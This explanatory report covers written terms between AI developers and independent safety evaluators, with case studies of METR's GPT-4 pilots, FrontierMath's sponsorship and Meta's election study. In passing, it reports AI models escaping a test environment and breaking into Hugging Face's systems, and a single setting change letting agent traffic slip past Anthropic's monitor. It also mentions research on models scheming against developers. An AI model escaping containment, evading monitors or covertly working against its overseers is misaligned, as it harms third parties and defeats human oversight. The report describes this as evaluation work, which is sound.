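# Written principles for partnerships between AI developers and independent safety organisations

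## What outside safety organisations do for AI developers, and what an agreement covers

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few others. They test their own models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and let outside organisations do some of the testing. These organisations are usually called evaluators, though some companies call them assessors. Before an evaluator sees anything non-public, it and the developer agree in writing on what it may examine, how long it has, who pays, what it may publish and what the developer may redact.

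NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) cites an estimate of a few dozen organisations in the field worldwide. Many of the best known are non-profits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies what AI models can do on their own and how well developers monitor them. SecureBio tests whether models know enough biology to help someone build a weapon, Redwood Research works on the risk that humans lose control of AI systems, and Transluce builds and studies evaluation methods. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which models covertly work against their developers. Other evaluators are businesses that also sell other products or services. Scale AI mainly supplies training data, and Faculty belongs to the consulting firm Accenture.

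Governments also have evaluators. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Singapore and Kenya. The American institute had no automatic right to test developers' models. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported in February 2025 that it could test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic because both companies had signed voluntary agreements in August 2024.

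### What evaluators do

The most common job is testing a model shortly before release. The evaluator gives the model questions or staged scenarios and studies its responses for capabilities, such as hacking a company, or tendencies, such as lying. How much a test can show depends on what the developer provides. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things a developer can provide in varying amounts: access to the model, information about it, and time.

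With black-box access, the evaluator can send prompts and read the model's responses, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access gives the evaluator full access, including the ability to read activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs) and gradients, and to train the model further to look for hidden behaviour. The same paper defines three levels that combine access with information: AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information.

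The level of access matters because a model that fails a dangerous task may be unable to do it or may be refusing, and evaluators often cannot tell which from prompts alone. But developers have their own reasons to limit access. An evaluator who can see the model's word probabilities can work out something about its size and architecture, which a competitor would like to know. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 in *Frontier AI Auditing* and found that most evaluators had only black-box access, the lowest level, and usually to the same product as any customer.

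Evaluators also get little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, and SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment to fit, but then got only four. AEF-1, a standard that evaluators wrote for themselves, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

Evaluators also review risk reports. Some developers publish these to explain how large they think the risks from their models are and why, and an evaluator checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In October 2026, SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

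Evaluators also investigate incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices working out how the models had behaved and why.

In the newest arrangement, the evaluator's staff work inside the developer for a period. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the systems that monitor its internal AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems. The fullest version gives the evaluator employee-level access, which means access to roughly the same systems, documents and colleagues as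 the developer's own safety staff. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised something like this in September 2026.

### Why the developer has to agree

Anyone with an account can test a released model, but the developer controls access to nearly everything else, including unreleased models, logs of what its agents have done, and the staff who know which safeguards are unfinished. Evaluators have no general right of access to any of these.

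An evaluator that tests only the released product would miss a good deal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release, and that they depend on the company's controls and habits as much as on the model. Its main example is the Hugging Face break-in, which a test of the finished model could not have caught. During three weeks at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single software setting made agent traffic look like something else, so the monitor was much less likely to check it. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and a tester using only the public product would have been very unlikely to find it.

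The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry's own body, says developers that consent to outside safety work gain confirmation of safety claims, independent methods and extra expertise. But because developers can refuse, they can also set conditions. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

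### The four parts of an agreement

In *Embedded Assessments*, Charnock and colleagues sort the terms of an agreement into four areas: access rights, security and information handling, evaluator independence, and legal protections. The areas are meant for on-site work, but they also suit a week of remote testing. A few words in any area can change what the evaluator is free to do, which is easiest to see with invented clauses.

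Access rights determine which systems, records and staff the evaluator can reach, and how it can ask for more. The paper recommends giving the evaluator the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and says that a developer who refuses a further request should have a specific reason and share it. Under this arrangement, the developer can no longer predict how much sensitive material the evaluator will see. For example, a contract might let the evaluator inspect "any record that it considers relevant to the monitoring system". Changing "it considers" to "the developer considers" would let the people under examination decide which unexpected findings the evaluator can follow up.

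The security terms cover company-managed laptops, activity logs, confidentiality agreements and limits on taking copies off site. These terms restrict the evaluator, but they can also increase its access, because a developer confident that nothing will leave the building can show more inside it. Bank supervision already works somewhat like this. Inspectors from the European Central Bank get a lockable room at the bank and read-only access to its systems. The terms become a problem when the developer controls the evaluator's own notes. A clause such as "The evaluator may remove its notes once the developer has checked them for trade secrets" is fairly mild, but without the words "for trade secrets", the developer could hold back a page because it was embarrassing.

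Independence is about conflicts of interest, the financial, career or personal ties that could bias a judgement. Safety organisations can manage these through disclosure, staff rotation and cooling-off periods before evaluators take jobs with companies they have examined. For example, American law requires certain senior bank examiners to wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. A ban on all ties would leave almost nobody to do the work. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and its work with non-public models give it reasons to stay on cordial terms with them, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work there. Accenture's position is more awkward because it has a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay directly for its evaluation work, as Tom's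 Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported.

Changing one verb in the payment clause can also make the fee depend on what the report says. Under the clause "the developer will pay the fee when the evaluator delivers its final report", the evaluator earns as much for a harsh report as for a kind one. If the fee is due when the developer "accepts" the report, the developer may be able to withhold payment for a harsh one.

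Legal protection mostly means a safe harbour, a promise not to sue over good-faith testing. Without one, an evaluator may test less or soften its findings for fear of a lawsuit. The agreement can also preserve the right to blow the whistle and set out what happens if a court demands the evaluator's papers. A federal court once made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A hypothetical safe harbour clause might read, "The developer will take no legal action over good-faith testing within the agreed scope." Adding "by methods that it has approved in writing" would remove the protection from an evaluator who improvises, and improvising is a large part of good testing.

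The paper treats publication, which is an issue for all of this work, as a separate question. The options range from saying nothing, to stating only that a review took place, to publishing a summary or a detailed report. The paper favours detailed reports at least every quarter. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the developer could not approve, change or block the text. The developer could remove only specified confidential information, and the evaluator would tell readers whether the missing material affected its conclusions. The paper also discusses an exit clause, which lets a developer stop the findings from being published as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the review. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but readers would know that a review had happened without knowing what it found. This is arguably worse than no review if people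 are reassured by the mere fact that one took place.

### Principle, contract and law

A developer's promise not to interfere with unfavourable findings differs greatly depending on whether it is made in a blog post, made in a signed agreement, or required by statute.

A published principle states what an organisation means to do, or thinks others should do. Apollo Research, an evaluator, published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) as a design it hopes developers will adopt. Company pledges are also published principles. In September 2026, for example, executives of six AI companies signed a document at the White House that included a promise to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. An organisation that breaks a principle mainly risks embarrassment, because outsiders can do little more than complain. When OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November,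 Zvi welcomed them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but complained that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged two months before.

A contract binds only the developer and the evaluator that signed it, and the public usually cannot read it. The evaluator could in theory sue to enforce it, but the developer would then be unlikely to work with that evaluator again.

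A legal duty applies without the developer's agreement, and someone other than the evaluator enforces it. The clearest example is Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026. DLA Piper (2026) describes it as the only American AI law that requires third-party audits. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that they must hand over all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish under the law, but may impose security and confidentiality rules. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case.

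The Illinois law is a partial exception to NPR's statement in September that no law mandates third-party evaluations. As the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out, the auditor checks only whether a company has kept to its own published safety framework, so the law turns the company's principles into obligations while specifying little about how demanding they should be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI falls between a principle and a law. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the drafters' statement that the code is voluntary, but a developer that signs it must have qualified independent evaluators test its models.

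### Two views of written terms

Until 2028, principles and contracts provide most of the protection for an evaluator's judgement. On one view, that protection is worth a lot. An evaluator that has agreed its access in advance can cite the agreement if a developer starts to narrow that access partway through, and one backed by a published standard can turn down a bad offer without seeming difficult. Readers can also see that SecureBio had four days with Astra, that OpenAI had agreed to five, and that the evaluators' own standard suggests 20 days, and can discount the results accordingly. If nobody had written down and disclosed the terms, the same test might have appeared in OpenAI's release documents as a reassuring line.

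The other view is that the terms make a dependent relationship look independent. The developer still picks the evaluator and owns everything the evaluator needs. "The companies can almost dictate terms to them," Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in African evaluation projects and joint tests by government institutes, where evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the necessary computing power, funding and model access were never more than partly independent. The danger is co-optation, in which an outside critic comes to serve the interests of the organisation it examines, often without meaning to. This makes the Astra disclosure less comforting. OpenAI gave SecureBio less time than it had promised, and although SecureBio politely disclosed this, it still did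 the work, which allowed OpenAI to tell the public that outside experts had tested its model.

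## Three earlier partnerships and the gaps in their terms

SecureBio could at least tell the public how little time it had with Astra. METR had no such right when it first tested leading models, and people came to believe that it had done far more testing than it had. Two other partnerships, one to build a mathematics test and one to study social media, had fuller terms but faced different problems.

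### METR's confidential pilots

METR started as ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI gave the team access to several versions of the model. The team looked for power-seeking abilities, roughly the skills a model would need to gain resources or influence on its own.

OpenAI listed the limits of this work in GPT-4's system card, the document of test results that a developer publishes alongside a model. The team could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on particular tasks, so it could not find out whether a little training would let the model succeed at tasks it had failed. It also had no access to the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would need tests of the final version and fine-tuning by the team itself. Anyone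 who had heard only that outside experts tested GPT-4 before release would not have known about these limits.

METR later wrote that people should not think of it as having "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations, all under non-disclosure agreements. METR had neither a right nor a responsibility to report its findings to anyone outside the companies, and there was no formal expectation that they would affect a decision to release a model. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

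For the public, the secrecy was probably the worst of these problems. If METR had found something alarming and the company had released the model anyway, METR's staff would have had to keep quiet or break the agreement. So outsiders could learn nothing from the absence of a warning from METR. The pilots were easier to defend as research. METR said its top priority was developing the science of evaluations so that governments, companies or other evaluators could use its methods, and informal access and free computing credits helped with that. But outsiders can mistake an arrangement that suits a research project for oversight.

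An Anthropic employee soon cited METR's disclaimer in an online argument about whether the company could do more. The employee called strong outside auditing a "fabricated option" because no organisation then seemed able to do it, and added that Anthropic had committed to seek comments from outside experts on its capability and safeguard reports and to fund new evaluators. A critic replied that METR's statement supported the opposite conclusion, because METR had said it was excited about trying and had named secrecy and poor access as the obstacles. Anthropic could remove both by sharing models with METR before release, giving it better access and letting it publish something about its findings. The critic didn't know whether this would turn out well, but thought Anthropic could try much harder. The critic also suggested that outsiders could audit Anthropic's security, which doesn't depend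 on the difficult science of testing models.

A member of METR's staff then conceded part of the employee's case. METR was short-staffed and could not promise thorough evaluations at short notice for every leading company. It also didn't want to discourage others from entering the field. But the staff member thought that companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity, especially for lighter work such as commenting on a draft safety policy or having a METR employee observe the company from inside. The staff member wrote that it would be "pretty misleading" to conclude that Anthropic was eager for outside oversight but had nobody useful to call. If METR signed a formal agreement and then lacked the staff to run a test, it would expect to say so publicly so that nobody blamed the developer.

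The METR staff member's view has held up best. In March 2026 a METR employee worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, and it's hard to see what could have prevented a smaller version of that earlier, except the lack of the company's consent. The Anthropic employee was probably right that nobody could have audited every major release, but that was a reason to start with less, which is what METR was offering. METR has since written its own rules for such work.

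### FrontierMath and its undisclosed sponsor

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, introduced a benchmark called FrontierMath in November 2024. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for comparing models, and FrontierMath's problems are difficult even for professional mathematicians. More than 60 mathematicians wrote them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch kept the problems private because a model that has seen the answers can score well without being good at mathematics. The contributors signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to discuss the problems by email. Because of these precautions, many people assumed that no AI company would have access to the problems.

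On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a record. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark. Epoch did not explain until January 2025, after contributors and other researchers had complained, what OpenAI had received in return.

Epoch AI set out the terms of its partnership with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark and owned them. It had both the problems and the solutions, except for a planned set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would hold back. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly as the sponsor,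 which it requested before the November launch and received shortly before the o3 announcement.

This last term did the most damage. A sponsor that controls when the public learns of its involvement also influences how people judge the work until then. There is no evidence that OpenAI planned the timing, but for its first six weeks FrontierMath looked independent of the company that owned its core problems.

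The contract restricted only some of what Epoch AI could tell contributors. Epoch acknowledged that it had been free to say an AI company was paying, but many contributors were not told even that. One of its staff said Epoch had told some mathematicians about the funding, but not systematically and without naming the company.

The omission mattered because a developer can use a private test to build models as well as measure them. A company that can run the test at any time can score dozens of small experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score. Some contributors thought they were helping the world notice dangerous progress, and might have refused to help OpenAI make that progress.

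The same member of staff said OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Critics told Epoch to get the promise in writing. One contributor doubted that this would be very reassuring, because outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept its word and companies don't always notice what is in their training data. That seems right, but a written promise would still have been useful. OpenAI would have faced a clearer legal risk if a whistleblower later showed that it had broken the promise, and a refusal to sign would also have been informative. But writing down the promise as Epoch described it would not have been enough, because it covered training and not the repeated testing that worried people most.

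An OpenAI researcher went further and said that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. This is plausible, since OpenAI had the problems for only a short time before it announced o3. But the statement was one employee's account of past work and did not limit what OpenAI could do with its next model.

The held-out problems were a better safeguard because they did not depend on a promise. If a model does about as well on problems whose solutions the developer has never had, it probably didn't get its score by memorising answers. But the set was unfinished, although Epoch's staff at first wrote about it as if it already existed. Epoch's lead mathematician said the team was still developing it. The mathematician personally believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

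Even a finished set would have exposed gross cheating but missed a modest advantage, because with only 50 problems, a model whose true success rate was 25% could easily score anywhere from about 13% to 37% by luck. OpenAI was also going to receive the text of the problems, and could in principle have paid mathematicians to solve them.

Epoch AI's staff member called the secrecy a mistake and said Epoch should have made openness with contributors a non-negotiable condition of the deal. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they took part, and to disclose both publicly without waiting to be asked. It also publishes a list of donations of $70,000 or more, which includes $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. These changes improve disclosure but don't address ownership. By then, OpenAI had commissioned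 a harder set of problems, which it would also own.

### The Facebook and Instagram election study

The 2020 study of Facebook and Instagram had some of the strongest written safeguards that any technology company has accepted, and its difficulty was not secrecy. The study is also unusually well documented, because an observer watched it for three years.

Facebook (2020), now Meta, announced that its own researchers would work with 17 academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected political attitudes during the American election. Social Science One, an organisation that arranges academic access to Facebook's data, chose Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University as leaders, and they picked the other 15. The company paid for the study but paid the academics nothing, a condition Tucker called "crucial to our independence" in an interview with Fortune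 (2020).

The academics also controlled the papers. The company could review drafts and remove confidential or personal information, but it could not veto publication. Anyone could read the contract online. Both sides agreed to pre-register the studies, recording the hypotheses and planned analyses before starting, so that nobody could quietly drop an unwelcome result. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* adds that Meta could reject a proposed design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons. This is close to what Charnock and colleagues now recommend for AI evaluators who want to keep editorial control.

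The first four papers came out in July 2023. In the best-known experiment, some users saw posts in reverse chronological order for three months, while others kept Facebook's usual algorithmic feed. The chronological group spent less time on Facebook, and the share of content from untrustworthy sources in their feeds was 68.8% higher. Their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly.

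Meta wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, presented the papers as further evidence that Meta's platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. *Science*, which had published three of the papers, objected to that interpretation, as did Michael Wagner, the University of Wisconsin professor whom Meta had invited to observe the project.

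Wagner had attended 350 online meetings and interviewed 41 people. In "Independence by Permission", published in *Science* with the papers, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but concluded that other companies and universities should not copy the arrangement. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) quotes his statement that "independence by permission is not independent at all".

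He explained his reasons at length to Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. One was that refusing Meta's money limited the academics' access to data. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which lets them handle the raw data. These academics declined, so they never had it on their own computers. They could check the code and watch a Meta researcher run an analysis on a shared screen. They stayed financially independent but had to rely on Meta to handle the data. AI evaluators face the same choice whenever a developer shows its internal records only to people on its payroll.

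The academics also could not ask for data they didn't know about. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data after all, explaining that another group on the project had a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. He did find Meta's staff open and helpful in discussions of method.

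Meta also influenced the order of the work. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and told Wagner that these were probably the least likely to find large effects. The academics agreed to this order, which could have an innocent explanation, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) later reported that removing political adverts from some users' feeds for six weeks also had no detectable effects on polarisation or turnout. This is only one paper, but it gives little support to the suspicion that Meta saved bad news for last.

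The limit on designs was more serious. Some academics wanted to invent new features and test whether they reduced polarisation, but Meta allowed only changes that needed no new engineering. The agreement permitted limits for logistical reasons, and this was arguably one, but Meta could interpret "logistical" broadly because only it knew what its engineers could do. The limit also meant that the researchers could not study whether Facebook might have built something better.

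Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, are harsher than Wagner. They call the project "performative collaboration", a partnership that puts a company's practical aims ahead of good research, and object that the academics all came from a circle that had already worked with Meta. A company that can choose honest researchers whose methods happen to suit it does not need to corrupt anyone. However, Wagner told Hendrix that some of the 17 were longstanding critics of Meta. Stroud and Tucker also objected when Meta wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers, and Meta waited.

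Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta had made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking system during the experiment, to hold back false claims of voter fraud after the election. The academics were comparing the chronological feed with the ranked feed, so Meta had altered one side of the experiment partway through. The paper on the chronological feed did not report the changes.

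Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in this period. The original paper had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes cut the ranked feed's share by 24% for the whole experiment and did not affect the chronological feed, the gap without them would have been about 22%. This rough figure is probably too harsh on the original paper, since the changes began only in the sixth week and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. The normal algorithm might still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but by a much smaller margin than readers had thought.

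It is less clear how this affects the finding on polarisation. If the emergency changes also made the ranked feed calmer, the experiment may have missed harm that the usual feed does over a longer period. The critics could not test this because they had no measurements of attitudes.

Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, report that the study's researchers acknowledged that the changes could have affected their results. The original paper had already warned that a different ranking system might produce different findings. According to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, Meta replied that it had been transparent with the researchers, and both Meta and the academics said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions. *Science* ran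 an editorial to alert readers, though its editor, Holden Thorp, thought no correction was warranted.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the changes secret and compare them to a factory fitting air filters only while someone measures its pollution. Not all of the changes were secret, since the New York Times had covered some, but Bagchi and colleagues wrote that the public did not know the exact timing or effects of most. The comparison also suggests that Meta made the changes because it was being studied, which nobody has shown. Meta had an obvious reason to restrain false claims after a disputed election, even without the study.

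Meta's agreement with the academics protected what they could write, and by all accounts Meta respected that. But the agreement seems to have done much less to ensure that the platform they were studying stayed the same, or that readers would learn of any changes. Pre-registration couldn't solve this because it bound only the researchers, leaving Meta free to change its platform. The GPT-4 pilot had a similar weakness, since ARC Evals tested earlier versions and OpenAI released a more capable one. An evaluator can guard against this with a clause that fixes the version under test, or one that requires the developer to report every relevant change and lets the evaluator publish a list of them.

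Some social media researchers have since found a way to work without asking platforms for permission. Science Media Centre Spain describes an experiment, published in November 2025, in which an American team used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 volunteers on X, formerly Twitter. Over ten days, polarisation rose when volunteers saw more hostile political content and fell when they saw less, a result that the Centre describes as contradicting the Meta study. The two results may be compatible, since the X team singled out hostile posts on a different platform, in a different election. X had no say in the experiment's design. Evaluators can work in much the same way on an AI model that anyone can use, but not on one that a developer is running only inside the company.

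## Rules that evaluators have written for themselves

An evaluator needs a company's permission to study a model running inside that company, but it can decide beforehand what to ask for and what to refuse. Several evaluators began publishing rules for these decisions in late 2025. Apollo Research published *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) on 26 November. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, released *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (AEF-1) on 4 December.

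### AEF-1

The organisations that wrote AEF-1 were also among the first to use it. Transluce founded the AI Evaluator Forum, and NPR names Transluce's head of governance, Conrad Stosz, as the Forum's chair. METR says on its *Careers* page that it contributed to the standard, and SecureBio describes itself as a co-developer. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, links to work by all three as examples of early adoption.

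Transluce's *Governance* page calls AEF-1 "a standard and checklist". The standard covers access and resources, conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, openness about methods and results, and protection of sensitive information. SecureBio's *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* (2026) explains what SecureBio does under each heading, which shows what the standard means for a working evaluator.

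SecureBio tests a version of the model as close as possible to the one the developer will release, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. ARC Evals did not have this access for GPT-4. SecureBio also asks for a copy without safety filters or safety training, because someone may find a way around the released model's refusals. It tells readers which version it used for each test and says in its public report if its access was too poor to support a judgement.

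SecureBio can make these disclosures itself, but it can only ask for the unfiltered copy. An evaluator with a bad deal can therefore comply with AEF-1 by describing the deal honestly, which probably makes the standard easier to meet than the words "minimum operating conditions" suggest. With Astra, for example, SecureBio seems to have stayed within its rules by disclosing that it had four business days, although the standard suggests 20.

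SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment and sometimes takes no payment. To manage conflicts of interest, it discloses which in every public report. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it does not allow any AI developer organisational or financial control over its work. It also discloses other ties that could bias a particular assessment.

This part of AEF-1 has attracted the most criticism. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes an imaginary brother and sister who start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and founds an evaluator that their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, plus equity. He also worries that the company won't invite him back if his report is harsh,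 so he writes a kind one.

The story is meant to illustrate several gaps in AEF-1. According to Bak-Coleman, the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and its rules on family, friends and colleagues are too soft. An evaluator must disclose if a competitor owns part of it, but the standard does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling it. Donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. AEF-1 also can't stop an evaluator's hope of future access from influencing its current evaluation.

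Most of these gaps look fixable. SecureBio's ban on control by any AI developer already covers competitors, and a one-line rule could require staff to disclose job offers. Donors' investments are harder to address, because an evaluator would have to ask its supporters about their finances and some would refuse. No rule an evaluator writes for itself can remove the worry about being invited back, because the developer decides whom to invite.

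AEF-1's rules on analysis give the evaluator control of its methods, its interpretation of the evidence and its text. SecureBio shows the developer a draft before publication so that the developer can point out confidential business information. Developers may not redact results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. If SecureBio removes anything, it tells readers whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

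That last rule is good because readers usually can't tell whether a black bar covers a server address or the main finding. But it is hard to decide what counts as confidential. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quotes a person familiar with past dealings who said that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. Suppose a new training method made a model more deceptive. The method would be a trade secret, but it would also explain the finding, so the company could object to publication without wanting to hide bad news.

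Under AEF-1, evaluators should also publish enough about their methods for readers to interpret the results. SecureBio lists the tests it ran, the software and settings it used, the scores, the versions of the model and how long it had access to them. It has also promised to say which of its tests it keeps private, which it shares with collaborators and which anyone can download.

Evaluators of biological risks cannot publish everything they find, because a detailed account of what a model got right could help someone build a weapon. SecureBio decides what to withhold by consulting a list called the BioTIER refusal set, experts from universities, civil society and governments, or both. This is sensible, but readers must then trust SecureBio about the most alarming results, just as they would otherwise have to trust the developer.

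Nobody seems to check whether evaluators follow AEF-1. The AI Evaluator Forum wrote in its September letter that conditions like these should be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced", which suggests that enforcement was still missing. SecureBio's rules provide for a dated log of changes to them, but not for outside inspection of its work. Readers can check whether a report states the evaluator's funding and the length of its access, but they can't tell whether somebody softened a paragraph after a phone call.

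### What SecureBio adds

SecureBio's other rules mostly concern cheating on tests, which was the main worry about FrontierMath. SecureBio keeps some questions within the organisation and regularly compares a model's score on these with its score on the rest. If the model does much better on the questions that others have seen, it may have learned them in training. SecureBio also puts canary strings into its tests, which are distinctive pieces of text that help reveal whether a test has leaked onto the public internet, where developers collect training data.

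When SecureBio runs private tests for developers, it withholds the answers and scoring information, even for questions outside the secret set. It reports only overall statistics, so a developer can't see which questions its model failed and train it on those. Contracts also forbid companies from training on any part of the tests. SecureBio says its procedures would still prevent harmful misuse if a company broke the contract.

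This is much stronger than the verbal promise OpenAI gave Epoch AI about FrontierMath. SecureBio also runs its private tests itself, so a developer can't quietly score dozens of experimental models and keep whichever changes help. A developer could still learn something from the totals by commissioning many assessments, but cheating this way would be slow and conspicuous.

SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, to stop people from taking its findings out of context. It did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A company can quote only the most reassuring parts of an evaluator's findings in its release document, but readers can find the rest in a separate report. If SecureBio discovers a mistake or changes its mind, it publishes a correction.

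But the promise leaves SecureBio some discretion. It publishes where it thinks public disclosure is "appropriate", and elsewhere says it plans to publish when necessary and helpful for transparency. There are good reasons for this discretion in biology, but an evaluator under pressure could also use such wording to excuse silence. A firmer rule would require evaluators to announce every completed assessment, even when they can't publish the results.

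### METR's money and its ties to developers

METR has a simpler rule and takes no money from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, since a company's staff could otherwise donate in its place. Refusing these donations probably costs METR a lot of money, because people who work at AI companies are among the most likely donors to AI safety.

METR nevertheless secured commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates* page, for work that includes risk assessments, evaluating monitoring systems and investigating incidents. Its named supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative based at the conference organisation TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute.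 A small part of METR's income comes from advising the European AI Office under contract.

The exception is free use of AI models. Developers charge for their models by the token, a unit of text roughly the length of a short word, but several give METR free tokens. METR calls the amount "significant" and uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. Free tokens for testing a developer's own model seem harmless, since it would be unreasonable for the developer to charge for that testing, but those for METR's everyday engineering are closer to a subsidy, which a company could withdraw at any time. METR has $71 million in new commitments, so it could presumably pay for at least some of this itself.

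METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy and a page of principles called "our approach to working with AI companies". The policy commits METR to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in each assessment. Under this policy, METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies.

In September 2026 METR published a summary of its tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which shows how its rules work in practice. METR did the tests under an unpaid agreement. According to Tom's Guide, it disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the summary but that METR approved the final text. METR also told readers that the summary did not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether its behaviour follows its intended goals and constraints.

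Anthropic's editing is a little uncomfortable because, although METR had final say, readers can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed or how they were worded before. SecureBio only lets a developer identify confidential information in a draft. METR could easily fix the problem by publishing a list of Anthropic's edits, or by letting companies mark confidential information and nothing else.

METR's staff also accept limits on what they can know and say. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", which cover areas including access to unreleased models, relationships with developers, policy work and funding. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer's model they are testing, what it can do and when the tests will take place, and they use codenames when they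 discuss it.

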